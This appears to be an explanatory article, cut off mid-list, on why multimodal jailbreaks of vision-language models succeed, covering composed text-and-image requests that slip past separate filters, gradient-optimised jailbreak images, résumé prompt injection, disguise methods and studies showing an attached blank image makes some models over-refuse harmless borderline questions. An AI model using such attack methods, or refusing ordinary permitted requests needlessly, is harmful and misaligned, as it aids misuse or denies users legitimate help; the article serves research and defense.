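# Why multimodal jailbreaks succeed: filters, trust and instruction-following in vision-language models

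## What is a multimodal jailbreak, and what is supposed to stop it?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. A user can upload a photograph of a circuit board and ask what one of the parts does, or upload a scanned form and ask for a summary. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can do this, as can many models whose weights anyone can download. Developers give these models safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. A multimodal jailbreak is an input of image and text that gets a model to answer a request its safety training should make it refuse.

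The image in a multimodal jailbreak may contain the whole request as printed words, supply half of a request whose other half the user types, or have nothing to do with the request. Most research on attacking multimodal systems involves images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) compares 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses in detail. Of these, 58 involved images or video, and 21 aimed to get past safety training.

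### How a VLM reads an image

A language model inside the VLM, called the backbone, generates the text. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. An image contains no tokens, so the VLM has to create them from the image.

LLaVA, an open model from 2023, shows the steps in a simple form. A vision encoder, which is a separate neural network, divides the picture into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a vector. LLaVA borrowed its encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. The encoder's vectors are the wrong length for the backbone, and nothing in the backbone's own training prepared it to use them. A projection, in the first LLaVA a single matrix of trainable numbers, therefore converts them into vectors of the right size. The results are image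 tokens. LLaVA places them ahead of the text tokens, and the backbone processes the two in the same way. (They still tend to occupy separate regions of the model's internal space, which researchers call the modality gap.)

Software also wraps the conversation in a chat template, a fixed layout with markers for where the developer's instructions, the user's turn and the model's answer begin. Some models add markers around the image tokens too. The backbone passes the whole sequence through its layers, and at each layer an operation called attention lets the vector for one token take in information from others. For example, the vectors for the words "this part" in a question can take in information from the image tokens about which part the user means. After the last layer, the backbone assigns a probability to every possible next token. The system produces every answer, including a refusal,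 by picking one of these tokens, adding it to the sequence and repeating the process until the answer is complete.

LLaVA is an adapted model, made by adding an encoder to a finished language model. Its makers first trained only the projection, on 595,000 images with captions, then trained the projection and the backbone together on a smaller set of instructions about images. An adapted model starts with whatever refusals its backbone learned from text. The main alternative is a natively multimodal model, which Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, define as one trained from the ground up on all its kinds of input. They trained 457 models of various designs and found that those with an image encoder had no inherent advantage over those without one.

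Adapted models remain common. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) says that most VLMs use the joined design, and *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) notes that many multimodal models add vision to a language model pretrained on text alone. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports a growing shift towards including images from the start of training, and gives Llama 4, Gemini and Kimi K2.5 as examples.

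The word "native" needs some care, however. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, distinguish three designs:

- Late fusion, in which a projection feeds the encoder's output to an existing language model.
- Mid-fusion, in which features from separate encoders enter a joint multimodal backbone.
- Early fusion, in which a single network handles every kind of input in one shared space, without independent encoders.

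An and colleagues count mid-fusion as native, so a "native" model in their sense can still have a separate vision encoder. Papers also classify the same model differently. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* classifies Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, as late fusion, while An and colleagues classify it as native mid-fusion. We also can't tell from either label what a model's safety training contained. A developer could train a model on images from the start and still teach it to refuse using mostly typed examples.

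### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and adversarial examples

The usual definition of a jailbreak comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which predates most work on jailbreaks that use images. In a jailbreak attack, someone takes a request for something the model was trained to avoid and submits a modified version of it to try to get an on-topic response. In a multimodal jailbreak, the image is part of the modification. *Jailbroken* sorted outcomes into refusals, on-topic responses and unclear cases, such as a response that misunderstood the question. It did not grade the answers for accuracy, because the aim was to find out whether refusal had failed.

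Prompt injection is a different attack, in which the user is the victim. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a forbidden answer from the model. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model handles for the user, such as a web page or a photograph, and the model follows those instead of the user's. The planted instructions need not ask for anything that safety training covers. For example, some job applicants have hidden white text in their résumés so that an automated screener will rate them well. This harms the recruiter using the screener, even though the hidden text doesn't ask for dangerous information. The two attacks can overlap, since planted instructions may contain a jailbreak.

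An ordinary adversarial example is an input that makes a model get something wrong. It is often an image with changes too small for a person to notice, which might make a classifier label a picture of one animal as another. Wei and colleagues point out that a jailbreak aims to bring out an unsafe capability rather than an error. A jailbroken model may have identified everything in the picture correctly. Jain and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal rather than the method because, they note, attackers often use the kind of small image changes that corrupt a model's perception to weaken its refusals as well.

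### What a request meets on its way through

Deployed systems seldom rely on safety training alone. An input filter, which is a separate classifier, may check a request before it reaches the model, and the model may then refuse it. If the model answers, an output filter can check the answer before the user receives it. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Path to Astra* describes such a system for GPT-6 Astra, with trained refusals, system-level classifiers and detection of abuse after the fact. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI's system has also included activation classifiers, which check the model's internal activity for signs of cyberabuse. For its image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes a monitor that checks all text and images going into the tool, blocks generation if any of them violates policy, and then checks the finished picture. A VLM writes text instead of making images, but its filters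 can also check both input and output.

Much of the difficulty comes from composed requests, in which the text and image are each harmless alone but harmful together. Suppose a photograph shows an ordinary product, X, and the text asks how to do an ordinary operation, Y, on "the item in the picture". Shops sell X without restriction and people do Y to many things, but safety training teaches models not to explain how to do Y to X.

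At the input stage, a system might use one classifier for text and another for images. The text classifier receives a question about Y and an unnamed item. The image classifier receives a picture of X. Each classifier passes its input, which is the correct result for that input alone. A filter can catch this request only if it receives the text and the image together and can detect their combined meaning.

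The model's encoder turns the picture of X into image tokens, and attention lets the model link the words "the item in the picture" to those tokens. If the system has checked the image and text separately, this is the first time they are combined. Whether the model refuses now depends on its safety training, which has to make the start of a refusal more probable than the start of a helpful answer, even if the request resembles nothing in the training examples.

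If the model answers, the output filter is the last check. It can be better placed than the input filter to catch the harm, because the answer may name X and state the result plainly. But the answer may also keep using "the item" while listing the steps of Y, and then a filter that checks the answer without the image lacks the same information that the text classifier lacked at the start. Jain and colleagues treat it as a central feature of multimodal jailbreaks that inputs which look harmless separately can form a harmful request when combined.

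### Two general causes of failed safety training

Wei and colleagues studied text-only attacks and proposed two reasons why a model that has learned to refuse a request might answer a modified version of it.

One proposed explanation for why jailbreaks work is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims usually agree. An attacker can write a request that makes them conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing a very improbable continuation of the text so far. The model's training strongly discourages both. Once an answer has begun cooperatively, training on ordinary text also favours continuing over abruptly refusing.

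To test this, the researchers took attacks that add instructions about the form of the answer and changed only those instructions. One such attack got GPT-4 to answer 22% of 32 harmful requests, but only 6% when a neutral instruction replaced the original. Another attack's success rate fell from 25% to zero when the researchers reversed its rules. With only 32 requests, these drops amount to five and eight answers, so their exact sizes mean little, but both are in the direction the explanation predicts.

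The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model's pretraining, the first stage in which it learns from a very large body of text, covers many more kinds of input than its safety training, so the model can have abilities that the safety training never covered. Wei and colleagues showed this with requests in a machine-readable encoding. GPT-4 answered 34% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, but only because it was less capable. 91% of its responses were unclear, mostly because it could not decode the request.

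The team argued that neither cause should disappear as models grow. The conflict between aims is part of the training objective itself. The published objective behind GPT-4's line of models included a penalty for drifting away from the original language model, which works against safety training whatever the model's size. Larger models also gain new abilities that safety training has to cover. The team also concluded that a filter needs to be about as capable as the model it protects, or it will pass requests that only the model can interpret.

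Both causes extend to images, and the survey *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies them to multimodal models. Mismatched generalisation would occur if safety training uses mostly text, because a picture of a request is then an unfamiliar form of input that the model can still read. Competing objectives would arise if the user's typed text asks the model to complete or explain what the picture shows, because obeying that instruction can conflict with refusing.

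The two causes are still hypotheses. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the commercial models they tested and described their confirmation as indirect. Their strongest attacks also exploited both causes at once, so the success of those attacks does not show which cause was responsible. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair a prominent hypothesis and said the specific reasons for failure were not well enough understood.

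The models in the 2023 experiments are also long out of date. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the company's own tests in a single subject area, so they provide little evidence about images. OpenAI's safety overview for the model links the improvement to new training techniques for robustness. That fits reasonably well with the 2023 argument that scale alone would not solve the problem.

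### How researchers count success

Most of the evidence on jailbreaks is reported as an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. The name is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the rate counts requests rather than individual attacks. It therefore does not show how many attempts each request gets.

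Under a best-of-k rule, a request counts as answered if any of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that five attempts all fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41%. The reported rate has quadrupled even though the attack and the model are unchanged. With ten attempts, it would be 65%.

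The formula is a poor guide to a whole test set because real requests differ in difficulty. If a model always answers one request in ten and never answers the rest, the attack success rate on a single attempt is also 10%, but it stays at 10% however many times the attacker tries.

An attack can look better than its rival because it was given more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31% on the same model. The first method had 392 responses per request to choose from, and the second had one. In their own experiment, they sent 160 unmodified requests from an earlier study to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with output randomness set high. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had reached 88% on that model, also with about 50 attempts but under a different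 judge. Some of the requests were barely harmful, such as one asking how adult websites charge their subscribers.

Best-of-k is a valid measure because a determined attacker can try many times. Wei and colleagues used the same logic when they reported that, for every one of their 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked on GPT-4. But a best-of-28 figure should be compared with other best-of-28 figures.

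How a study judges success matters at least as much. Early studies often searched the response for stock refusal phrases and counted the attack as a success if they found none. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) applied that test to attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data. The test gave a success rate of 96.0% across three models and 50 requests. The rate was 2.7% when a language model scored the same attacks on whether the response refused and how specific and convincing it was. The researchers also read 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or answering it.

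Most recent studies use a language model or a purpose-built classifier to judge whether a jailbreak succeeded. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of these judges with human labels on English text. The best agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of responses in one dataset and wrongly counted 5.8% of the failures as successes. A widely used alternative did much worse on a second dataset that excluded outright refusals, where about 35% of the successes it reported were failures according to the human labels. These errors may be systematic, since *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that earlier automated judges overstated success, partly because jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the model's answers worse.

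Even a small error rate distorts low scores. If a model gives a harmful answer to 5% of requests, a judge that recognises 90% of harmful answers and wrongly counts 6% of harmless ones will report a rate of about 10%, with 4.5% coming from real harmful answers and 5.7% from mistakes. Errors can also create a difference between models where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two systems each fail on half of all requests and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge still reports failure rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

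The judges that Mu tested take a written question and a written response. In a composed request, the typed question is only part of what the user asked, so the judge also needs the image, or a written version of the full request, to tell whether the response is harmful.

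## Can an image that says nothing about the request change the answer?

If a model's refusals depended only on what the user asks, attaching a blank white picture to a request for dangerous information would not affect whether the model refuses. Researchers can therefore use blank or unrelated images to test whether the presence of an image alone affects refusal.

An image that says nothing about the request can change the answer on at least one older model. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, on HADES, a collection of harmful requests for testing VLMs. Adding a blank image to the harmful text raised the jailbreak success rate by 28.13%. The text still stated the request openly, so the image was not hiding it from the model.

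The content of an image also matters. In another experiment on the same model, Wei, Li and colleagues covered pictures related to the harmful requests with different amounts of random noise. The attack success rate was lowest with pure noise and rose as the picture became clearer.

Different irrelevant images can also have different effects. In *SafeBench*, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) paired the same harmful requests with four kinds of image: solid black, solid white, random noise and ordinary pictures unrelated to the text. Of these four, black images produced the highest attack success rate on one open model, CogVLM, and the lowest on another, LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B. Two other models had about the same rate with all four. Ying and colleagues never sent the requests without an image, so their results don't show whether an irrelevant image makes an attack more likely to succeed than no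 image does.

### One blank canvas for every prompt

These early tests used harmful requests and mostly open models with fairly weak refusals. In a September 2026 preprint, *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues also tested harmless requests and included commercial models. They sent each prompt twice, once as text alone and once with a blank white canvas. The image file was identical for every prompt, so it could not carry information about any particular one.

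The harmless prompts included neutral instructions and borderline questions, which sound harmful but aren't. For example, someone who wants to protect a relative might ask how con artists win people's trust. The harmful and borderline prompts came from the same benchmark, whose makers built both sets the same way. The researchers used 100 prompts of each type and added no filters of their own.

The table shows the change for four hosted models, which run on a company's servers. The first number in each cell is for text alone and the second is for text with the canvas.

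| Model | Neutral prompts refused | Borderline prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |

The canvas made three of the four models refuse many more harmless requests (over-refusal), but it had little effect on the fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from refusing about one borderline question in eight to refusing nearly two in three. Refusal rates for neutral instructions hardly changed, except on Flash-Lite, so the models had not simply become reluctant to answer anything that came with a picture. Zhang and colleagues describe the change as a shift in the refusal threshold, which mainly affects requests that were already close to it.

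On the same three models, success on harmful prompts fell by 5 to 18 points. These falls are less certain than the rises in over-refusal, because fewer prompts changed. The researchers used a paired test that counts only the prompts whose outcome changed. If the canvas had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, 18 harmful prompts went from answered to not answered and none went the other way. The chance of 18 tosses all landing the same way is

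2 × (1/2)^18

or about 1 in 130,000. On GPT-4o mini only five prompts changed. Five tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time, so that fall could easily be luck.

The borderline sample covered only deception and harassment, because it consisted of the first 100 prompts in a benchmark file sorted by topic. The researchers repeated the test on the three affected models with 300 prompts spread evenly over ten topics, including privacy, self-harm and violence. Refusals rose by 52 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36 on GPT-4o mini, slightly more than in the first test. On Flash-Lite they rose by 35 points, compared with 23 before. Refusals rose in every topic on every model, though the most affected topic differed between models.

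Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose a share π of requests is harmful, and one harmful answer is k times as bad as one needless refusal. The canvas then does more good than harm only if k is greater than

((1 − π) / π) × (rise in needless refusals / fall in harmful answers)

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the second fraction is 51/18, or about 2.8. If one request in 100 is harmful, the first fraction is 99, so a harmful answer would have to be about 280 times as bad as a needless refusal. That may be true of some requests, such as those about weapons, but it is much less plausible for others. The calculation also applies only to requests that sound harmful, since the canvas hardly affected the neutral ones. A company would need to know what share of these harmful-sounding requests are actually harmful, which could be much higher than the share in all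 its traffic.

### What the controls rule out

Attaching an image makes the input longer, changes the form of the request, runs the vision encoder, and may change how the company's servers handle the request. Zhang and colleagues tested some of these possible explanations separately, in several cases using Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model they could run on their own machines. With the canvas, its refusals of borderline prompts rose by 32, 28 and 29 points in three separate runs, comparable to the rise in the hosted models. They had picked it from five open models because it showed a large effect, so it is not a typical open model, but the repeated runs make it unlikely that the effect was a fluke.

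The length of the added input does not explain the result on Qwen3-VL, which turns a large blank canvas into about 2,300 image tokens. When the researchers replaced the canvas with the same amount of repetitive, neutral text, the model refused 54% of borderline prompts, the same share as with no addition. With the canvas, it refused 86%.

A company's filters, rather than the model, might also cause the refusals. To check this, the researchers ran Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, both through a commercial host and on their own machines. The canvas raised refusals by 7 points in both cases. This is a weak test, because little can be inferred from such a small effect about the cause of a 51-point rise. Qwen3-VL is better evidence, since it showed a large effect with no company filter. A model's weights alone can therefore produce the effect, although filters may still add to it on the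 hosted models.

Images other than white canvases also raised refusals. A line drawing of a rabbit raised them by 48 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31 on GPT-4o mini and 52 on Flash-Lite. On some models, the choice of image affected how much refusals rose. On Flash-Lite, a black canvas led to 22 more refusals per 100 prompts than a white one of the same size. On Qwen3-VL, colour made little difference, but a canvas 1,536 pixels square led to 16 more refusals per 100 prompts than one 256 pixels square. On GPT-4o mini, refusals stayed within a range of 8 points whatever the colour, size or content.

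Telling the models to ignore the image removed only about a quarter of the effect. The researchers did this by adding a system message, an instruction that a developer places ahead of the conversation, saying that the image was a placeholder with no bearing on the request. Refusals fell from 64% to 52% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 43% to 36% on GPT-4o mini and from 34% to 28% on Flash-Lite, though the last change was not statistically significant.

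On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same message made things much worse. The canvas alone had done nothing to this model, but the canvas and the message together raised refusals from 15% to 47%. The researchers then took the image away and built up the message in stages:

- With no system message, the model refused 14% of borderline prompts.
- A message asking it only to respond to the text raised this to 24%.
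- Adding that any attached file was a placeholder raised it to 40%.
- Changing the word "file" to "image" left it at 39%.

So this model refused more often after reading about an attachment that did not exist, though part of the rise came from having any system message at all. On Qwen3-VL, however, attaching the canvas raised refusals by 20 points even when both versions of the prompt contained the same mention of an image, so the mention does not explain the effect on that model.

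A language model, GPT-5 mini, judged which responses were refusals, and an image might change the style of a response enough to cause it to misclassify the response. Two other judges, one of them from a different developer, gave similar results on the responses they rescored. The researchers also compared GPT-5 mini with human labels on 100 responses from another experiment. It overcounted refusals by about 4 points more with an image than without one. With so few labels, the true difference could be as large as 16 points. That would still leave most of the 51-point rise on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it could account for much of the 23-point rise first measured on Flash-Lite.

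### Open models that did not react, or reacted the other way

The canvas had very different effects on other open models. The table below gives the results for five of them, again with text alone first and the canvas second.

| Model | Borderline prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53% → 82% | 2% → 1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 48% → 55% | 5% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38% → 37% | 4% → 7% |
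| Pixtral-12B | 4% → 2% | 48% → 81% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10% → 2% | 37% → 76% |

InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL showed no significant change in either column. On Pixtral and LLaVA-1.5, the canvas made harmful answers far more common. On LLaVA-1.5, the outcome changed for 39 harmful prompts, all of which went from no harmful answer to a harmful one. Zhang and colleagues had chosen LLaVA-1.5 because of the earlier blank-image result, which they read as a rise of 28 percentage points. They measured a rise of 39 points, using different prompts and a different judge.

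Some of that rise may come from fuller answers to requests the model already answered, rather than answers to requests it had refused. In one LLaVA-1.5 example about phishing, the model given only the text warned that the activity was illegal and then answered anyway. With the canvas, it left out the warning and gave a detailed guide. The researchers describe the canvas as removing the model's safety framing without changing its knowledge.

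The older and newer findings do not conflict, because the same experiment found that the same image can have opposite effects on different models. Most of the results fit the idea that attaching an image shifts a model's threshold for refusal, making some models more likely to refuse and others less likely. With an image attached, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more borderline prompts and gave fewer harmful answers. LLaVA-1.5 gave more harmful answers and refused fewer borderline prompts, although the fall in refusals was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

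This account also explains why some models seem to change their behavior on only one kind of prompt. Pixtral already refused only 4% of borderline prompts, so its refusal rate could hardly fall. Qwen3-VL already answered only 2% of harmful prompts, so the canvas could hardly reduce that rate. A study that tested only harmful prompts would have found no effect on Qwen3-VL, even though the canvas caused it to refuse 29 more harmless questions in every 100.

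The researchers also tested the canvas on harmful requests that Qwen3-VL answered more often, to see its effect when there was more harm to prevent. These requests were written in plain English, mathematical notation or computer code. The canvas lowered the attack success rate from 17% to 7% on the plain requests, and from 52% to 40% on one of the two mathematical versions. On the code version, the rate rose from 63% to 73%. That rise narrowly missed statistical significance, so the test needs repeating. If the rise is real, the same image can make the model more or less likely to refuse depending on how the user words the request, which a single movable threshold can't explain.

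### What decides the direction?

Differences in safety training are a plausible explanation. LLaVA-1.5 is an adapted model that learned to refuse largely from text, so mismatched generalisation would make its refusals less reliable when an image is attached. Developers of newer models may have added training examples that pair harmful requests with images. A model could then learn to treat any image as a reason for caution, and refuse harmless requests that include one.

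Three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models give this idea some support. The canvas raised refusals of borderline prompts by 8 points on Qwen2-VL-7B, 1 point on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 28 points on Qwen3-VL-8B, though only the last rise was significant. But the developers also changed the vision encoder and the pretraining data between versions, so we can't attribute the larger rise to safety training. Qwen2-VL-7B already refused 72% of these prompts without an image, which left less room for an increase.

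Other results fit the idea less well. Zhang and colleagues sorted open models into rough tiers by the strength of their safety training, but effects ranged from 0 to 32 points across four models in the same tier. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite share a developer and generation, yet only Flash-Lite reacted strongly to the canvas. The researchers found no label that predicted how a model would behave, and they could not inspect the internal states of the hosted models. Wei, Li and colleagues link jailbreaks on open models to a shift in the models' hidden states, but that does not explain why an image should make other models more cautious.

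If people who attach images make harmful requests more often, an attachment is weak evidence of risk, and it might be sensible for a model to be more careful when it receives one. Zhang and colleagues can't rule this out, because they had no data on real users. But they argue that a sensible response would not depend on whether a blank canvas is black or white, since neither colour is evidence about the request. Flash-Lite's responses did vary with the colour of the canvas.

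The colour result is a good argument against treating the behaviour as a well-calibrated response to risk, but a weaker argument about where the behaviour came from. A model that learned a rough link between images and harmful requests could easily apply it unevenly to blank canvases, which were probably rare in its training. The result therefore still fits the explanation based on safety training.

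Text-only safety results may not apply once a user attaches a picture, and they can either overstate or understate the model's safety. A test of how a harmful image affects refusal also needs a version with an irrelevant image. Without it, researchers can't separate the effect of the image's meaning from the effect of having an image at all. All four hosted models in the 2026 study have newer successors, which would need their own tests.

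### Images optimised against a particular model

Unlike a blank canvas, an optimised image is designed to make harmful answers more likely. An attacker with a copy of a model's weights can use a computer to search for one. To a person, the image may look like noise or an ordinary photograph, and it need not show anything related to the request.

Pixels make this search much easier than words do. A program can make a pixel very slightly brighter, and the probability of a given answer then changes very slightly too. With the model's weights, the program can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the answer. This set of effects is called the gradient, and the program can use it to adjust every pixel at once, then repeat the process. (Stored pixels take whole-number values, but the steps between them are small enough for this to work.)

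A program can't change a word by a tiny amount, the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter. It has to replace one token with another, and a single replacement can change the meaning completely. Gradients can suggest which replacements to try, but the program still has to test them, because gradients measure the effect of tiny changes and the effect of a whole new token is hard to predict from that.

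In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) studied more than 40 open VLMs. They optimised jailbreak images against 30 of them individually and against three groups of eight. Each image worked on every model it had been optimised against, and a single image worked for many different harmful requests. Models with safety-trained backbones were jailbroken about as quickly as those without.

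The images almost always failed on models they hadn't been optimised against. Sharing a vision encoder or backbone with the attacked model made no difference. Optimising an image against eight models at once did not help it work on a ninth. This matters for closed models such as Claude and Gemini, because outsiders can't calculate gradients without the weights. Their usual alternative is to optimise an image against an open model and hope that it transfers.

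Schaeffer and colleagues found some transfer only between nearly identical models. They optimised an image against one VLM, then tried it on three others that had started from the same weights but had seen extra training data. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the responses were. The image raised the other models' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, while the attacked model reached about 87.5%. Further training also weakened the attack. After three passes through the training data instead of one, the same model scored about 40%, not far above its score of about 30% without an attack. When they optimised an image against eight close relatives of a target, it usually worked almost as well on the target as a direct attack.

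One exception concerned the projection between the encoder and the backbone. Some developers, including LLaVA's, train it in two stages, while others train it together with the backbone from the start. Images optimised against as many as eight closely related one-stage models did not transfer at all to a two-stage version built from the same parts. The researchers concluded that how image information enters the backbone is critical for transfer. An optimised image seems to exploit the details of that connection, which vary between models even when the encoder and backbone are the same.

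They also suggest that the images fail to transfer because the search has too much freedom. An earlier text attack that did transfer between models chose 20 tokens, and the number of possible combinations is about 100 digits long. The number of possible colour images 512 pixels square is nearly two million digits long. With so many options, the search can find an image that exploits one model's quirks without relying on weaknesses that other models share. This would explain why attacking eight models together took no longer than attacking one. It remains a conjecture, since the researchers did not test it by restricting the images.

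Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods, which they said might have given different results. Work on such methods has continued. Zhang and colleagues list a 2026 paper by Cui and colleagues, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, among the attacks that aim for patterns that work across models. The 2025 failures are good evidence about the methods Schaeffer and colleagues tried, but developers shouldn't assume that newer methods will fail too.

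## Is a harmful request more likely to be answered when its meaning is in the image?

Adding even a blank image to a request can change how often a model refuses it. Many multimodal jailbreaks also move the harmful meaning from the text into the image. If a model refuses less often when the same meaning is in the image, it has a cross-modal safety gap, though this gap is hard to measure.

### What a fair comparison needs

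If a test pairs a picture of someone forcing open a window with the typed question "How do I break into a house?", the model can refuse because of the text alone. The test then measures how the model handles harmful text rather than harmful images. Testing the image requires a typed question that is harmless on its own, such as "How is the person in the picture doing this?"

Harmful wording left in the text (textual leakage) can make a model look safer with images than it is, because the model may be refusing the text. It can also lead researchers to blame the image when the model answers a request it would have answered anyway. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, point out that two existing benchmarks, MM-SafetyBench and BeaverTails-V, pair harmful images with harmful questions and so mix the effects of image and text.

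Replacing the harmful words with a picture makes a request less exact. A person pictured at a window may be a burglar or someone who has lost their keys, so a model that explains what they are doing has not clearly failed. The closest match to a typed request is usually the same words printed in an image.

The model may also misread the image, so a test needs to count misunderstandings separately from refusals.

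### The same requests with eight kinds of image

Li and colleagues built a test that separates the effect of the text from the effect of the image. They tried each of 472 harmful requests with three kinds of typed text: the request itself, an unrelated harmless question, and a neutral question asking for the steps of the activity shown. They paired each text with eight image conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful picture, and harmful words in three visual styles. This gave about 11,300 prompts for each of ten open models, six adapted and four released as natively multimodal. GPT-4o judged whether each response was a refusal.

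The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model refused in four of the combinations.

| Model | Harmful text, no image | Harmful text, harmful picture | Neutral text, harmful picture | Neutral text, harmful words in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 76.9 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.1 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 96.8 | 88.7 | 97.6 |
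| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.1 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 97.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 87.4 | 55.4 | 87.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

When the typed text was harmful, five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the requests regardless of the image, and adding a harmful picture changed their refusal rates by at most 5 points.

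The other five models' refusal rates varied more. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate was 14 points lower with a harmful picture than with no image. In about half of the cases that changed, it referred to the picture before answering. Qwen3-VL-2B, however, refused least often with no image. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's refusal rate was 11 points lower with a harmful picture, and InternVL3.5-8B's was 10 points lower when the image contained harmful words.

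The second and third columns show how much textual leakage can make a benchmark overstate a model's protection against harmful images. InternVL3.5-8B refused 91.5% of the time when the picture and text were both harmful, but only 57.8% when a neutral question replaced the harmful text. For GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, the rate fell from 67.8% to 10.4%.

When the accompanying text was neutral, models refused harmful pictures 10% to 93% of the time and harmful words in an image 62% to 100% of the time. Every model refused the words more often than the pictures. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on how much harmful text the model can read in the image, rather than on harmful visual content.

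The results also fit a simpler explanation, which is that a picture may only suggest what the user wants, whereas printed words state it. The pictures came from MM-SafetyBench or an image generator, so some may have shown the topic of a request without making the request clear. The judge marked each response only as a refusal or not, so a harmless description of an ambiguous picture counted the same as dangerous instructions. A refusal rate of 10% therefore does not mean that GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking gave harmful answers to the other 90% of requests.

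Harmful words in the image are a closer match for the typed request than harmful pictures are. On average, the ten models refused 93% of typed requests, 88% of requests with the harmful words in the image, and 65% of requests with harmful pictures. Eight models refused the words in the image less often than the typed request, but for five of them the difference was under 5 percentage points. The other two, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-9B, refused the words in the image slightly more often.

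Even the average gap of 5 points may be an overestimate. Li and colleagues chose requests that models consistently refused as text. This raises the refusal rate for text but not necessarily for images, so some gap would probably appear even if the models treated both the same. The researchers also limit their conclusions to requests of this kind. Models may behave differently with borderline requests, as several did with the blank canvas.

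The unrelated harmless questions tested whether a harmful image would cause over-refusal. Without an image, the models refused between 1% and 6% of these questions. They refused 4% to 42% with a harmful picture and 11% to 60% with harmful words in the image.

These refusals were unhelpful, but they show that many models react to harmful content in an image. Some models are much better than others at distinguishing questions about that content from unrelated ones. When the image contained harmful words, Qwen3.5-9B refused every neutral question about the activity but only 11% of unrelated questions, while Qwen3-VL-32B refused 98% and 55%, respectively.

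### Disguised requests in text and image versions

Li and colleagues used requests that were easy to recognise. Attackers often disguise theirs, and a disguise may work better in one channel than the other. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, compared text and image versions of several disguises on six models. They started from 159 requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and used four types of attack on images:

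- Encoded requests, which the model has to decode.
- Object replacement, in which the surroundings imply an object that the image does not show.
- Word replacement, in which the surroundings imply a missing word.
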